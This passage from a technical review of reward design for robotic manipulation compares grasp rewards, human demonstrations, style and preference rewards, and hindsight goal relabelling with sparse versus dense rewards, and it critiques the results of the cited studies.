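In simulation, the grasp reward made a much smaller difference than the training schedule. Its gain of 5.4 percentage points is about twice the spread between training runs, and each version had only three runs. Average grasp quality rose from 0.032 to 0.045, still well below 0.08, the lowest value the code allows for Q*. The hand therefore still loses initial grasp quality, but less than without the reward.

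The effect on the real hand was much larger. With the grasp reward, it reached 27 of the 30 planned targets, compared with 8 without it. Counting only attempts up to and including the first miss in each trial, the success rate was 93% with the reward and 50% without it. Without the reward, the hand often lost contacts one by one until the object fell. A weak grip may hold for one target in simulation but fail on a real hand that has to reach three. The evidence is limited because the real test used one trained policy per version and the same starting grasp and targets in every trial.

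The grasp reward did not improve precision. The median errors at reached targets were 6.4 mm and 5.9° with it, and 4.8 mm and 4.7° without it. The comparison is uneven because the robot reached 27 targets with the reward and only 8 without it. Six of those 8 came from the two trials that completed the sequence, so the errors without the reward come mostly from that version's best trials.

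## Unnatural hand motions and their correction with human demonstrations

A robot hand can earn a high return, meet the success condition and still move in a way no person would. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (Ding, Chen et al., 2023) describes simulated fingers that twist around each other after throwing an object. The reward has no term for how the fingers should move. This isn't specification gaming in the usual sense, because the robot does the task.

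### Many motions, one return

Farama's *Adroit Hammer* documents a dense reward for a simulated five-fingered hand that has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail:

| Part of the reward | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Palm's distance from the hammer | −0.1 per metre |
| Hammer head's distance from the nail | −1 per metre |
| Nail head's distance from the board | −10 per metre |
| Overall joint speed | −0.01 × speed |
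| Hammer lifted more than 4 cm | 2 |
| Nail head within 2 cm of the board | 25 |
| Nail head within 1 cm of the board | 75 |

Only the reward terms for the palm's distance and the joint speed depend directly on the hand. A grip that leaves the palm 5 cm further from the hammer lowers the reward by 0.005 points per step, which is negligible compared with the 75 points for a driven nail. If the hammer moves the same way, the reward is almost the same whether the hand closes its fist around the handle or clamps it between two fingers.

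Specifying only where the fingertips should go leaves much of the hand's posture open, because a fingertip's position has three coordinates and a finger with four joints can usually reach it in a range of postures. *Enforcing Human-like Kinematics in Dexterous Piano Playing via Adversarial Posture Regularization* (Qiu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers that follow only fingertip positions often force the joints in between into contorted shapes.

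When several motions earn the same reward, training tends to keep the first one that works. Suppose a hand has learned an awkward pinch that lifts an object six times in ten, but has rarely tried a full grasp, which works one time in twenty. The algorithm makes the pinch more likely, so the hand tries the full grasp even less. Retraining from a different random start may not help. Ding and colleagues say that such runs tend to end up with the same few behaviours, so they added a term to the training objective that encourages policies to differ.

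### When an odd motion matters

An unnatural motion can strain a real robotic hand if it holds joints at the ends of their range or moves them needlessly. Ding and colleagues argue that human-like motion uses less energy and protects the joints, which is plausible for a human-like hand but less so for a three-fingered claw. Needless motion also adds work for the motors, and Robohub's *Dexterous manipulation with reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that real hands often heated up quickly during training and needed pauses to avoid damage.

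Shukla and colleagues trained a hand to catch objects using a reward with no fingertip term, and found that a strategy that works in one simulator can fail elsewhere.

An odd motion is harmless if it stays well within the limits of the joints and motors and still works when the object's weight, size and friction change. A designer can test for both without asking whether the motion looks human. Appearance matters mainly when people work beside the robot, since they may find an odd motion hard to predict or trust.

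### Four tasks for a simulated hand

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) gave an early and clear account of unnatural hand motions in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*. They used ADROIT, a simulated hand with 24 joints, and four tasks: carrying a ball to a target, turning a pen to a target orientation, unlatching and opening a door, and hammering in a nail.

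They trained the hand with DDPG and with the natural policy gradient, an on-policy method related to PPO. With a sparse reward, random exploration led to success only in the pen task. With carefully shaped rewards, the natural policy gradient reached high success rates, but DDPG failed despite considerable tuning.

The shaped rewards guided the objects much more closely than the fingers. Farama's *Adroit Relocate* documents the current version of the ball task, in which the reward falls by 0.1 points per metre between the palm and the ball, and rises by 1 point when the ball is more than 4 cm up. Once the ball is lifted, the reward also falls by 0.5 points per metre between the palm and the target, and by the same amount per metre between the ball and the target. There is a bonus of 10 points when the ball is within 10 cm of the target, and of 20 when it is within 5 cm. Balancing the ball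 on the back of the hand could therefore earn nearly as much as gripping it firmly.

The trained hand picked up the ball with a finger in what the paper calls a "socially unacceptable" position, gripped the hammer strangely, and used its wrist oddly to unlatch the door. The ball-carrying policy was also fragile because it had adapted to one ball and failed when the weight and size changed.

### Imitation first, then trial and error

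To correct this, Rajeswaran and colleagues collected 25 successful demonstrations per task. For three tasks, a person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual-reality headset controlled the simulated hand. The pen was too hard to handle without a sense of touch, so they took its demonstrations from a policy already trained on a well-shaped reward.

Training starts with *behaviour cloning*, in which the policy learns to copy the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state. The cloned policies usually failed on their own. In the hammer task, they often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail.

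The policy then trains by reinforcement learning with only a sparse reward. Each update also pushes it towards the demonstrated actions, with the weight

w = 0.1 · 0.95ᵏ · A_max,

where k is the number of updates so far. A_max is the largest *advantage* in the current batch, which measures how much better an action did than the policy's average. The factor 0.95ᵏ halves about every 14 updates and is down to 7% after 52. The demonstrations therefore guide the policy strongly at first but don't hold it back once it is as good as they are.

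The table gives the simulated robot time needed to reach a 90% success rate.

| Task | Demonstrations, sparse reward | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, sparse reward | Speed-up over shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 5.77 h | 98 h | never | 17× |
| Hammer | 6.1 h | 50 h | never | 8× |
| Door | 4.67 h | 16.2 h | never | 3.5× |
| Pen | 3.33 h | 96 h | 322 h | 29× |

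The paper describes the speed-up for the ball as almost 30-fold, but its figures give 17-fold. The largest speed-up is for the pen, but a trained policy, not humans, supplied the demonstrations for that task, and the 3.33 hours exclude the time spent training that policy. The other three tasks are better evidence for the value of human data.

To test robustness, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the ball's mass sevenfold and its size by a factor of 2.5. The policy trained with demonstrations was much more robust to these changes than the one trained on the shaped reward. They then trained on many different balls at once. Training on the shaped reward did not produce a robust policy in the time it took to learn the task with a single ball, but training with demonstrations did. They plot these results but do not give success rates in the text.

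The comparison changes two things at once, because the policies with demonstrations also trained on a sparse reward. Some of the fragility could therefore come from the shaped reward itself. Training with both demonstrations and the shaped reward would help separate the two effects. The evidence for natural motion is also informal, since it consists of pictures and videos. (The next section covers demonstrations combined with goal relabelling.)

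### Low-cost hands in the real world

*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Gupta et al., 2018) applied the same method to real hands. Most of its experiments used a three-fingered, nine-joint claw that cost less than $2,500 to build. The claw had to turn a valve by 180°, flip a box that was free to spin about its long axis, and open a door while mounted on an arm.

For the valve and box, the reward was minus the remaining angle in radians, plus 10 within 0.1 radians of the target and a further 50 within 0.05. As in the hammer task, nothing in this reward specified how the fingers should move. (The printed door reward subtracts the square of the opening angle, which would penalise opening the door, so the sign is evidently a misprint.)

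A person demonstrated the task 20 times by moving the claw's fingers through it. These demonstrations were slow and far from ideal, but they more than halved the training time on both tasks. Training ended when the policy succeeded in all ten test attempts.

| Task | From scratch | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | 7.4 h | 3.0 h |
| Box | 4.1 h | 1.5 h |
| Door | 15.6 h | not reported |

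The exact times are uncertain. An earlier account by the same researchers on Robohub gives about 9 hours for the valve and 8 for the box without demonstrations, and less than 4 for each with them.

Zhu and colleagues describe the motions learned from demonstrations as gentler and easier for people to follow. The valve policy trained with demonstrations also handled changes in the valve's starting position better than the policy trained from scratch, but it did worse as they added more noise to its observations and actions.

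A designer can also smooth a hand's motion without human data. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues found that commanding joint positions caused much less vibration than commanding torques. A penalty on speed made the motion smoother too, but slowed learning because it discouraged exploration. They omitted the penalty on the real hand, and its behaviour was still safe.

### Tracking a person's movements

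More recent work often rewards the robot for following a recorded human movement. Human and robot hands differ in size and joints, so a step called *retargeting* first converts the recording into movements the robot can make. This tracking reward covers the whole movement, whereas UniDexGrasp's reward for reaching a proposed pose specifies only the final grip.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking*, use a sum of terms of the form

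w · exp(−e²/σ²),

where e is the error in one quantity, such as the object's position, the wrist's angle or the position of part of a finger. The width σ sets how closely the hand has to follow. If σ were 5 cm, an error of 5 cm would keep 37% of the term and an error of 10 cm only 2%. A further term rewards fingertip contacts that match the recording, and the episode ends if the hand or object strays too far. Episodes start at different points in the recording so that the hand can practise the later parts before it has mastered the earlier ones.

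A policy trained only in this way learns little beyond one movement. Kuang and colleagues therefore use some of their parallel simulations for tracking and the rest for reaching new goals. The goal-reaching simulations give a sparse reward for the object and a dense one for the wrist, but none for the fingers. One policy trains on both, so it can reuse the finger motions it learned from tracking.

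They tested this on 12 objects, training each policy on one recording of a few seconds and testing it on two similar recordings. In the table, a recording's score is the percentage completed before the object was more than 5 cm or 20° off course. In a separate test, the hand had to reach ten random goals in a row.

| Training | Training clip | Unseen clips | Share of random goals reached | All ten goals reached |
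|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and goals | 96.7% | 80.0% | 51.8% | 27.1% |
| Tracking only | 97.5% | 31.8% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Goals only | 8.5% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Policy of Kedia and colleagues, further trained for each object | 9.7% | 13.7% | 44.6% | 31.7% |

Adding the goals barely affected performance on the training clip but more than doubled progress on unseen clips. Kedia and colleagues' policy, which uses no human finger movements, completed all ten random goals slightly more often. It was originally trained on long tools, so the varied objects in this test put it at a disadvantage.

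The evidence that the hand still moves like a human hand on unseen clips is weaker. Its wrist was on average 14 cm and 73° away from the recorded one, and its position was no closer than with goals only. These averages are inflated because they include the time after a failure. The comparison does not measure finger posture, so the evidence for natural finger movement is how the motions look.

### A learned judge of natural motion

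A hand can also learn a general style of movement without following a particular recording. A second network, called a *discriminator*, learns to tell human movements from the robot's. The robot receives a style reward when the discriminator scores its movement as human.

Qiu and colleagues used this method for two simulated Shadow Hands playing the piano. They trained the discriminator to give a score D of 1 for human movement and −1 for the policy's. The style reward is

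max(0, 1 − λ(D − 1)²).

If λ were 0.25, the reward would be 1 for a movement that scores as human, 0.75 for a score of 0, and 0 for a score of −1. The total reward for the hands is a weighted sum of this reward and a task reward for pressing the right keys.

The human data was a single recording of 18.7 seconds of free playing, made with a consumer virtual-reality headset. It didn't match any of the four test songs. Qiu and colleagues compared the results with a method that tracks fingertip positions taken from video:

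| Measure | Change with the style reward |
|---|---|
| Key accuracy (F1 score) | 0.2% to 1.7% lower |
| Joint strain | 17% to 37% lower |
| Error in the natural coupling of finger joints | 39% to 63% lower |
| Unevenness in the curve of the fingers | 4% to 49% lower |

None of these measures is the discriminator's score, so the hands didn't improve merely by exploiting the discriminator. But "joint strain" is the distance of each joint from the middle of its range, which only roughly approximates wear. The discriminator also receives no data on sideways finger movement, because the headset measured it poorly, so it doesn't constrain that part of the posture.

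If the style reward is too large relative to the task reward, a hand could collect most of its return by moving gracefully without doing the task. *Manipulate as Human* (2025), which applies a style reward to tool use, sets the balance between the two manually before training. Qiu and colleagues also report that posture can briefly worsen in very fast passages, when the controller that positions the fingertips dominates.

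### Choosing between clips

People can often recognise a natural movement even if they can't demonstrate it with a robot hand. Ding and colleagues showed five people pairs of videos from simulated tasks, most of them using two hands, and asked which looked more human. They then trained a reward model to give the preferred movement a higher score. In the standard formula for such models, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

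1/(1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))),

where R_A and R_B are the clips' scores. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a probability of 73%.

The model's input is a third of a second of joint positions and commands from a single hand, with no information about the object, so the same model can score different tasks. Ding and colleagues added its score to the task reward and repeated the process for four rounds, with 1,000 comparisons in each. The probability that people preferred the new policies to the original ones rose by 22.3%. They started with 20 tasks but dropped three that the policies rarely completed.

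The task reward matters here because a model trained only on human approval can reward behavior that only looks successful, as with the hand that hovered between the camera and the object. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that comparisons determine only the order of clips, not the reward at each step. For instance, adding 0.5 to every step's score changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but in a task that ends at success, it would give the robot a reason to delay finishing.

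### Starting from a human pose

*Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses much less information about the human hand. The method extracts the object's path and the hand's pose just before the object moves from one video with depth measurements. Training episodes start with the robot hand near that pose. The reward depends only on how closely the object follows its recorded path, measured with keypoints, so the robot's fingers can move differently from the human's.

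The method was tested on seven tasks with a real arm and an Allegro hand, with ten attempts at each. It outperformed replaying the person's converted movements by 55%, even when the replay adjusted for the object's starting position.

The simulated tests used the hardest task, in which the hand had to put a plate in a dish rack. The plate was too large to grasp while it lay flat, so the person demonstrating the task first tilted it against a wall. When the robot was rewarded for bringing the plate close to its final pose, it tried to lift the plate directly and got stuck. Following the recorded path led it to tilt the plate first.

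The starting pose mattered too. Starting the hand 20 cm further away gave some of the worst results, and starting above the plate with an open hand also failed. A good starting pose was enough for this task, since adding a reward for tracking the person's fingertips throughout the movement slowed learning and did not substantially improve the final results.

### Errors in retargeting

A retargeted movement can look right and still fail to hold an object. *OATH* (2026) points out that following recorded positions isn't enough to produce contact forces. A typical joint controller pushes harder the further a joint is from its commanded angle, so if the recording places a fingertip exactly on the object's surface, the finger stops there without pressing. *OATH* uses a policy that adds a correction to each command, moving the fingertip's target slightly inside the object so that the finger squeezes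 it.

*Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (2026) also adds learned corrections, because retargeted movements ignore the motors' torque limits, the coupling between tendons and the way the object responds. But small corrections can't make up for a poor recording. Lum and colleagues trained a policy to correct the replayed movement in the plate task, and it did much worse than their own method. They attribute this to inaccurate estimates of the human hand's pose.

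Better retargeting can greatly increase a policy's success rate. *TopoRetarget* (2026) aims to preserve the relation between the hand and the object during retargeting. In simulated pen spinning, policies that tracked its retargeted motions succeeded 87.5% of the time, more than 40 percentage points above policies that used other retargeting methods.

A reward can also compensate for noise in the recording. *DexMan* (2025) rewards the robot for moving parts of its hand towards the places where the person touched the object. It also adds a contact-direction term that discourages the robot from touching the object with the back of its hand. Most of the grasp rewards in an earlier section would allow such a hold.

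### What the human data costs

The amount of human data varies widely, and so does how far the researchers could reuse it.

| Study | Human data | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Rajeswaran and colleagues | 25 demonstrations in virtual reality | One task |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20 demonstrations on the real hand | One task |
| Kuang and colleagues | One clip of a few seconds | One skill with one object |
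| Qiu and colleagues | 18.7 seconds of free playing | Four songs |
| Ding and colleagues | 1,000 comparisons per round | Many tasks with the same type of hand |
| Lum and colleagues | One video, plus scans of the object and scene | One task with one object |

Even a short recording can need a lot of preparation. Lum and colleagues need both an accurate model of the object and software to track its pose. The tracking works less well on symmetric and shiny objects. Comparing clips requires no special equipment, but 1,000 comparisons at 10 to 20 seconds each take about 3 to 6 hours of people's time. Software that lets people compare groups of clips instead of pairs can speed this up. In an expert evaluation, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) collected 86.7% more preferences this way.

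### When the robot's own way works better

A movement that suits a human hand may not suit a robot hand with longer fingers or fewer joints. In the plate task of Lum and colleagues, the person lifted the plate with the ring and little fingers before grasping it. The much larger Allegro hand tilted the plate with its ring finger, then clamped it between its index and middle fingers. This grip suited the robot, but a strict tracking reward or a judge of how human the motion looked would have discouraged it.

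*DexMachina* (2025) reports similar differences between robots that learned from the same recordings. One robot closed a notebook as the person did, holding it in its left hand and closing the cover with its right. Another, with smaller hands and fewer motors, used both hands to steady the notebook and close the cover. An Allegro hand easily closed the lid of a kitchen mixer with its long fingers, while a Schunk hand made up for its shorter reach by moving its wrist more.

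## When sparse rewards with goal relabelling beat distance rewards

A demonstration gives a robot a success that it would hardly ever find by chance. *Goal relabelling* instead turns the robot's own failures into successes, by replaying a failed attempt as though the outcome it reached had been the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simple version, usually called HER. In the paper's experiments, a simulated arm learned three tasks from a sparse reward but failed with every distance reward tried. Most of the experiments described so far support the opposite conclusion, so the paper's choice of algorithm and distance rewards matters.

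### Relabelling one failed push

Suppose an arm has to push a box to a target 20 cm to the right. An attempt lasts 50 steps. The reward is 0 at each step when the box is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. The arm clips the box, which slides 12 cm forward and stops 23.3 cm from the target. The undiscounted return is −50, the same as if the arm had never moved. HER then does the following:

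1. It stores each step as a record of state, target, action, reward and next state. All 50 rewards are −1.
2. It takes the box's final position as a new target.
3. It copies the 50 records and puts the new target in place of the old one.
4. It recomputes the rewards. If the box first came within 5 cm of its final position at step 25, the first 24 copies keep their −1 and the other 26 get 0.
5. It trains on both sets of records.

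The policy and the Q-function both take the target as an input, so what the arm learns about pushing a box forward can carry over to other targets. The relabelled records are also accurate, because the target affects only which actions the arm takes, not how the box responds to them.

Step 4 works only if the code can calculate the reward for any target from what it has stored. That is easy for a distance or a tolerance test, but a staged reward that depends on past events, such as whether the hand has already lifted the object, would also need a record of those events.

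The method also needs an off-policy algorithm. The arm chose its actions while aiming to the right, and it might have acted quite differently with a forward target. The relabelled copies therefore don't reflect what PPO's current policy would do, but a Q-function can learn from them as from any other stored record. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* points out that ordinary stored experience is fairly close to the current policy because it comes from an earlier version of it, while relabelled experience can be very far from it. In 2018 the paper listed a PPO version of HER as an open problem.

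Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by choosing new targets from all the positions that the box reached later in the same attempt, not just the final one, and making four or eight relabelled copies of each record. With more than eight copies, performance fell because too few records with the real target remained.

Relabelling has two weaknesses. If the arm never touches the box, the new target is where the box already was, and the robot learns nothing about moving it from the relabelled copies. Relabelling can also overvalue actions with random outcomes. If an action sends the robot to a random state and ends the episode, it looks perfect after relabelling, because the robot always arrives at the relabelled goal. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that HER is biased when outcomes are random and unbiased when they are deterministic. OpenAI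 had not seen the bias cause instability in practice.

### Three tasks and four distance rewards

Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simulated Fetch arm with a two-finger gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box across a table with the gripper's fingers locked. In the sliding task, it had to hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it had to carry a box to a point 10 to 45 cm up.

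With the sparse reward and no relabelling, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. A bonus for reaching rarely visited states helped slightly, and only with sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly. Relabelling also helped when every episode had the same target, although the arm learned faster when the targets varied.

The researchers then replaced the sparse reward with

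r = λ·dᵖ − d′ᵖ,

where d and d′ are the distances from object to target before and after the step, λ is 0 or 1, and p is 1 or 2. With λ = 0 the reward is for closeness, and with λ = 1 it is for progress. The table applies the four versions to the box that starts 20 cm from its target, with distances in metres.

| Reward | Box left alone | Failed push, ending 23.3 cm away | Good push, ending 5 cm away |
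|---|---|---|---|
| −d′, per step afterwards | −0.200 | −0.233 | −0.050 |
| −d′², per step afterwards | −0.040 | −0.054 | −0.0025 |
| d − d′, total for the push | 0 | −0.033 | 0.150 |
| d² − d′², total for the push | 0 | −0.014 | 0.0375 |

DDPG did not solve any task with any of these rewards, with or without relabelling, though −d′² did best. Rescaling the rewards, clipping large distances and adding a term that rewarded moving the gripper towards the object did not make any of them work. In some experiments the agent learned not to touch the box.

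The likely reason, based on the table, is that the sparse reward doesn't penalise a bad push, while all four distance rewards score it below leaving the box alone. A 10 cm push in a random direction from 20 cm away raises the average squared distance from 400 to 500 cm². To reduce the distance, the arm has to push within about 76° of the direction to the target. When the box is 6 cm from the target, the same push has to be within 34°, and at 5 cm or less no push of that length helps. Under a distance reward, an arm with poor control therefore does best to leave a nearby box where it is.

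### Dense rewards that worked, but less well

A year later, *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* compared sparse and dense rewards again, each with and without relabelling. It used new versions of the Fetch tasks and added a simulated Shadow Hand, which had to move its fingertips to target positions or turn a block, an egg or a pen. Each combination had five training runs.

All four combinations of sparse or dense reward, with or without relabelling, learned to move the Fetch gripper to a point, a task with no object. On pushing, sliding and pick-and-place, relabelling with the sparse reward worked best. This time relabelling with the dense reward also worked, but less well. Without relabelling, DDPG usually learned more easily from the dense reward, so the sparse reward's advantage on these tasks depended on relabelling.

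With relabelling, the sparse reward again did significantly better than the distance reward on the hand tasks. DDPG without relabelling often failed to learn at all. The pen was the hardest object to manipulate, and even the best combination did not fully solve the pen task.

The paper doesn't explain why agents trained with relabelling and dense rewards learned in 2018 after failing to in 2017. The later networks had 256 units per layer instead of 64, and the later policies also observed velocities, so either change could have helped. All four combinations used the same learning settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. Tuning these separately for the dense reward might have narrowed the gap.

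### Four explanations for the gap

The two papers offer four explanations for the poor results with dense rewards, but neither runs an experiment that isolates any of them.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that distance rewards failed because they don't match the success condition. In their pushing tests, an attempt succeeded if the box ended within 7 cm of the target. Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 cm away, while another hits the target exactly nine times in ten and misses by 30 cm the tenth time. Squared distance favours the first policy, which never succeeds, with an average final reward of −0.0064 against −0.0090 for the second. Plain distance ranks them correctly, at −0.08 and −0.03, but it also failed, so this kind of mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Adding a completion bonus greatly raised the success rate of the button-pressing arm described earlier, which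 indirectly supports the idea that the mismatch matters.

They also suggest that distance rewards punish exploratory moves. The agents that avoided the box are the most direct evidence for any of the four explanations, but the paper doesn't report how many did this. Relabelling should soften the effect, because a failed push makes good progress towards its own relabelled target. A reward that credits only new closest distances, like the one Kedia and colleagues used, would remove the punishment and so test the idea, but neither paper includes this test.

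*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* argues that a dense reward makes the value function harder to fit because, for the hand, the Q-function has to represent a distance between positions and a difference between rotations, while with a sparse reward it only has to separate success from failure. This somewhat understates the difficulty with a sparse reward, since the network still has to learn how long success will take. With −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.98, a state 10 steps from lasting success has a value of about −9, and one 30 steps away has a value of about −23. Measuring the Q-function's error under both rewards would test the explanation, but the paper doesn't report that.

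The paper also suggests that distance rewards may do worse because they bias the robot towards the direct route. When turning an object in the hand, it may be better to secure a proper grasp first, even if this briefly turns the object the wrong way. A reward based on the remaining angle favours turning it straight away. If this bias is the main cause, a staged reward that rewards the grasp first should do better, but neither paper combined such a reward with relabelling.

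*ARCHER* (2018) tested a different cause, the bias that relabelling introduces. To correct this bias, it gives relabelled experience higher rewards than real experience. With a shaped reward, this method beat standard HER but still ended up performing worse than with the other rewards, so correcting the bias closes at most part of the gap.

### Which dense rewards the comparison covers

The distance rewards from 2017 are much simpler than most of those in earlier sections, with no success bonus, grasping reward or stages. The two progress versions resemble potential-based shaping, but they replace the task reward instead of adding to it, so the policy-invariance theorem does not apply. Andrychowicz and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple shaping that uses no knowledge of the task. They note that successful manipulation without demonstrations usually relied on more complicated rewards,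 and cite the brick-stacking reward of Popov and colleagues.

*Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training* (Nagpal, Krishnan and Yu, 2020), a small study, found the opposite when it added distance terms to the sparse reward. It used HER on the Fetch pick-and-place task and compared when training levelled off.

| Reward | Approximate training epochs to convergence |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 650 |
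| Sparse, with a penalty mainly for vertical distance | 500 |
| Sparse, with weighted distance penalties on all three axes | 400 |
| Sparse, with a fixed penalty for each axis not yet aligned | 700 |

The distance penalties on all three axes worked best when made ten times larger, while the fixed penalties had to be ten times smaller. Before that change, the robot avoided vertical movement because the penalty for straying from the other two axes was too large. The paper plots one training curve per reward, so some of the differences could be due to chance. It also describes the penalties as measured from the gripper to the goal, but it describes the default reward the same way, and that reward actually uses the object's position.

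The 2017 success at pick-and-place also needed help. Half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers could not train any policy otherwise. They later found this unnecessary if some targets were on the table and some in the air, as in the 2018 version of the task. This is probably because the arm learns to handle the box when the target is on the table, and then sometimes lifts it by accident. Relabelling can't produce that first lift, but it can turn one accidental lift into many successes.

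The sparse-reward policy for pick-and-place also worked on a physical Fetch arm. It succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after the researchers retrained it in simulation with 1 cm of random error in its observations. However, a policy can still exploit a sparse reward, as the one that moved the table did.

### Stacking with demonstrations

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) removed the episodes that started with the block already in the gripper and kept all the pick-and-place targets in the air. HER then failed completely because random actions almost never grasped the block.

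They added 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. In every update, the algorithm draws some records from these demonstrations. It also pushes the policy towards the demonstrated action whenever the Q-function gives that action a higher value than the policy's own. Optionally, some episodes start partway through a demonstration. The combined method solved pick-and-place, and it learned pushing about four times as fast as HER alone.

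The harder test was stacking up to six blocks, with the bottom one already in place. The sparse reward is 1 when every block is in position and 0 otherwise. The "step" reward is the number of blocks in position minus 1, so it rises with each block the arm stacks. The table gives success rates.

| Blocks and reward | Demonstrations and HER | The same, with starts from demonstrations | Imitation alone | HER alone |
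|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | not reported | not reported |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | not reported | not reported |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | not reported | not reported |

With three blocks, the method needed both demonstrations and relabelling, since demonstrations without relabelling never succeeded. With four blocks, partial rewards clearly beat the sparse reward, even when the sparse reward was combined with relabelling. The step reward, which changes only when a block reaches or leaves its place, raised success from 1% to 91%, or from 54% to 73% when episodes started from demonstration states. It has no distance term, so this result shows that rewarding completed stages can help when the all-or-nothing reward is too rare. The evidence for tall towers is thin, because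 each method had only two training runs with four and five blocks and one with six.

The step reward also caused stalling. When Nair and colleagues stopped pushing the agent towards demonstrated actions in the four-block task, it stacked one block and stopped. Adding a block risks knocking down those already stacked. Suppose the arm has stacked two blocks on the first, and a failed attempt at the next would knock both down permanently. Success would add 1 point per step and failure would remove 2, so an attempt raises the expected reward only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. With four stacked blocks at risk, the threshold is 80%.

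### Newer algorithms and larger simulations

Much recent work on grasping trains PPO in many parallel simulations. Standard relabelling doesn't apply in this setup, so dense rewards keep their advantage, as PPO's results on ManiSkill's PickCube task showed.

*Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two PPO runs on each of four tasks, such as putting a banana on a box, changing only the reward. The dense reward had stages from approach to release. The sparse reward was 1 for success at the last step. After 3 million steps, neither reward had produced a complete success, but the dense-reward policies reached the object in all four tasks, and one lifted the banana in 119 of 128 trials. The sparse-reward policies did not complete the reaching stage from ordinary starting positions, although a quarter of their training episodes began with the object in the gripper.

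In the other three tasks, the dense-reward policies stopped before grasping, perhaps partly because the step in reward between aligning the gripper and grasping can be small. A well-aligned gripper can earn about 3.85 points and a grasp starts at 4, so closing the fingers may add as little as 0.15 at first, and the reward also penalises disturbing nearby objects. Chopra and colleagues ran only six simulations in parallel, so their results don't show what either reward would achieve at a much larger scale.

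Yin and colleagues, whose varied starting states the first section described, trained at that scale. Their reward gives 1 for success and at most 0.1 each for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal. They report that moderate changes to these weights made little difference, and they credit most of the success to the range of starting states. With fewer parallel simulations, the policies learned to finish the task from near the goal but not to do all of it. They don't report a run without the two distance terms, so it's unclear whether a purely sparse reward would have been enough.

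A robot that can already do part of a task needs dense rewards less. *DenseReward* (2026) starts from a policy trained on demonstrations and improves it with PPO. Adding a learned progress signal to the sparse success reward worked as well as or better than the sparse reward alone. The method keeps the total progress reward on a similar scale to the success reward, which limits how much a policy can gain by stalling.

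Newer off-policy methods give mixed evidence. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) compares its method with the existing method ReBRAC on tasks where a Jaco arm must reach a point. ReBRAC did much worse than the paper's method with the sparse reward, but training it on negative distance instead made the gap 3.6 times smaller. These tasks have no object to grasp or knock away, so a distance reward is unlikely to discourage useful contact.

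*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) uses no reward at all, not even a sparse one. Its agent receives one example of the goal, a block in the left bin, and learns to reach it with contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to recognise which states tend to follow from which actions. The agent learned to move its hand, then push the block, then pick it up, before it had put the block in the left bin even once. The paper offers no clear theory of why this works.

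Evidence from real robots is weaker still. Yin and colleagues trained a policy in simulation, then taught a camera-based policy to imitate it. On a real arm, the camera-based policy succeeded in 85% of attempts at inserting a peg, 56% at screwing in a table leg and 15% at inserting a drawer. These figures measure transfer from simulation, not learning from a sparse reward on the robot. Nair and colleagues estimated that their pick-and-place training, about a million steps, would take roughly six hours on a physical arm, but they didn't run it on one.
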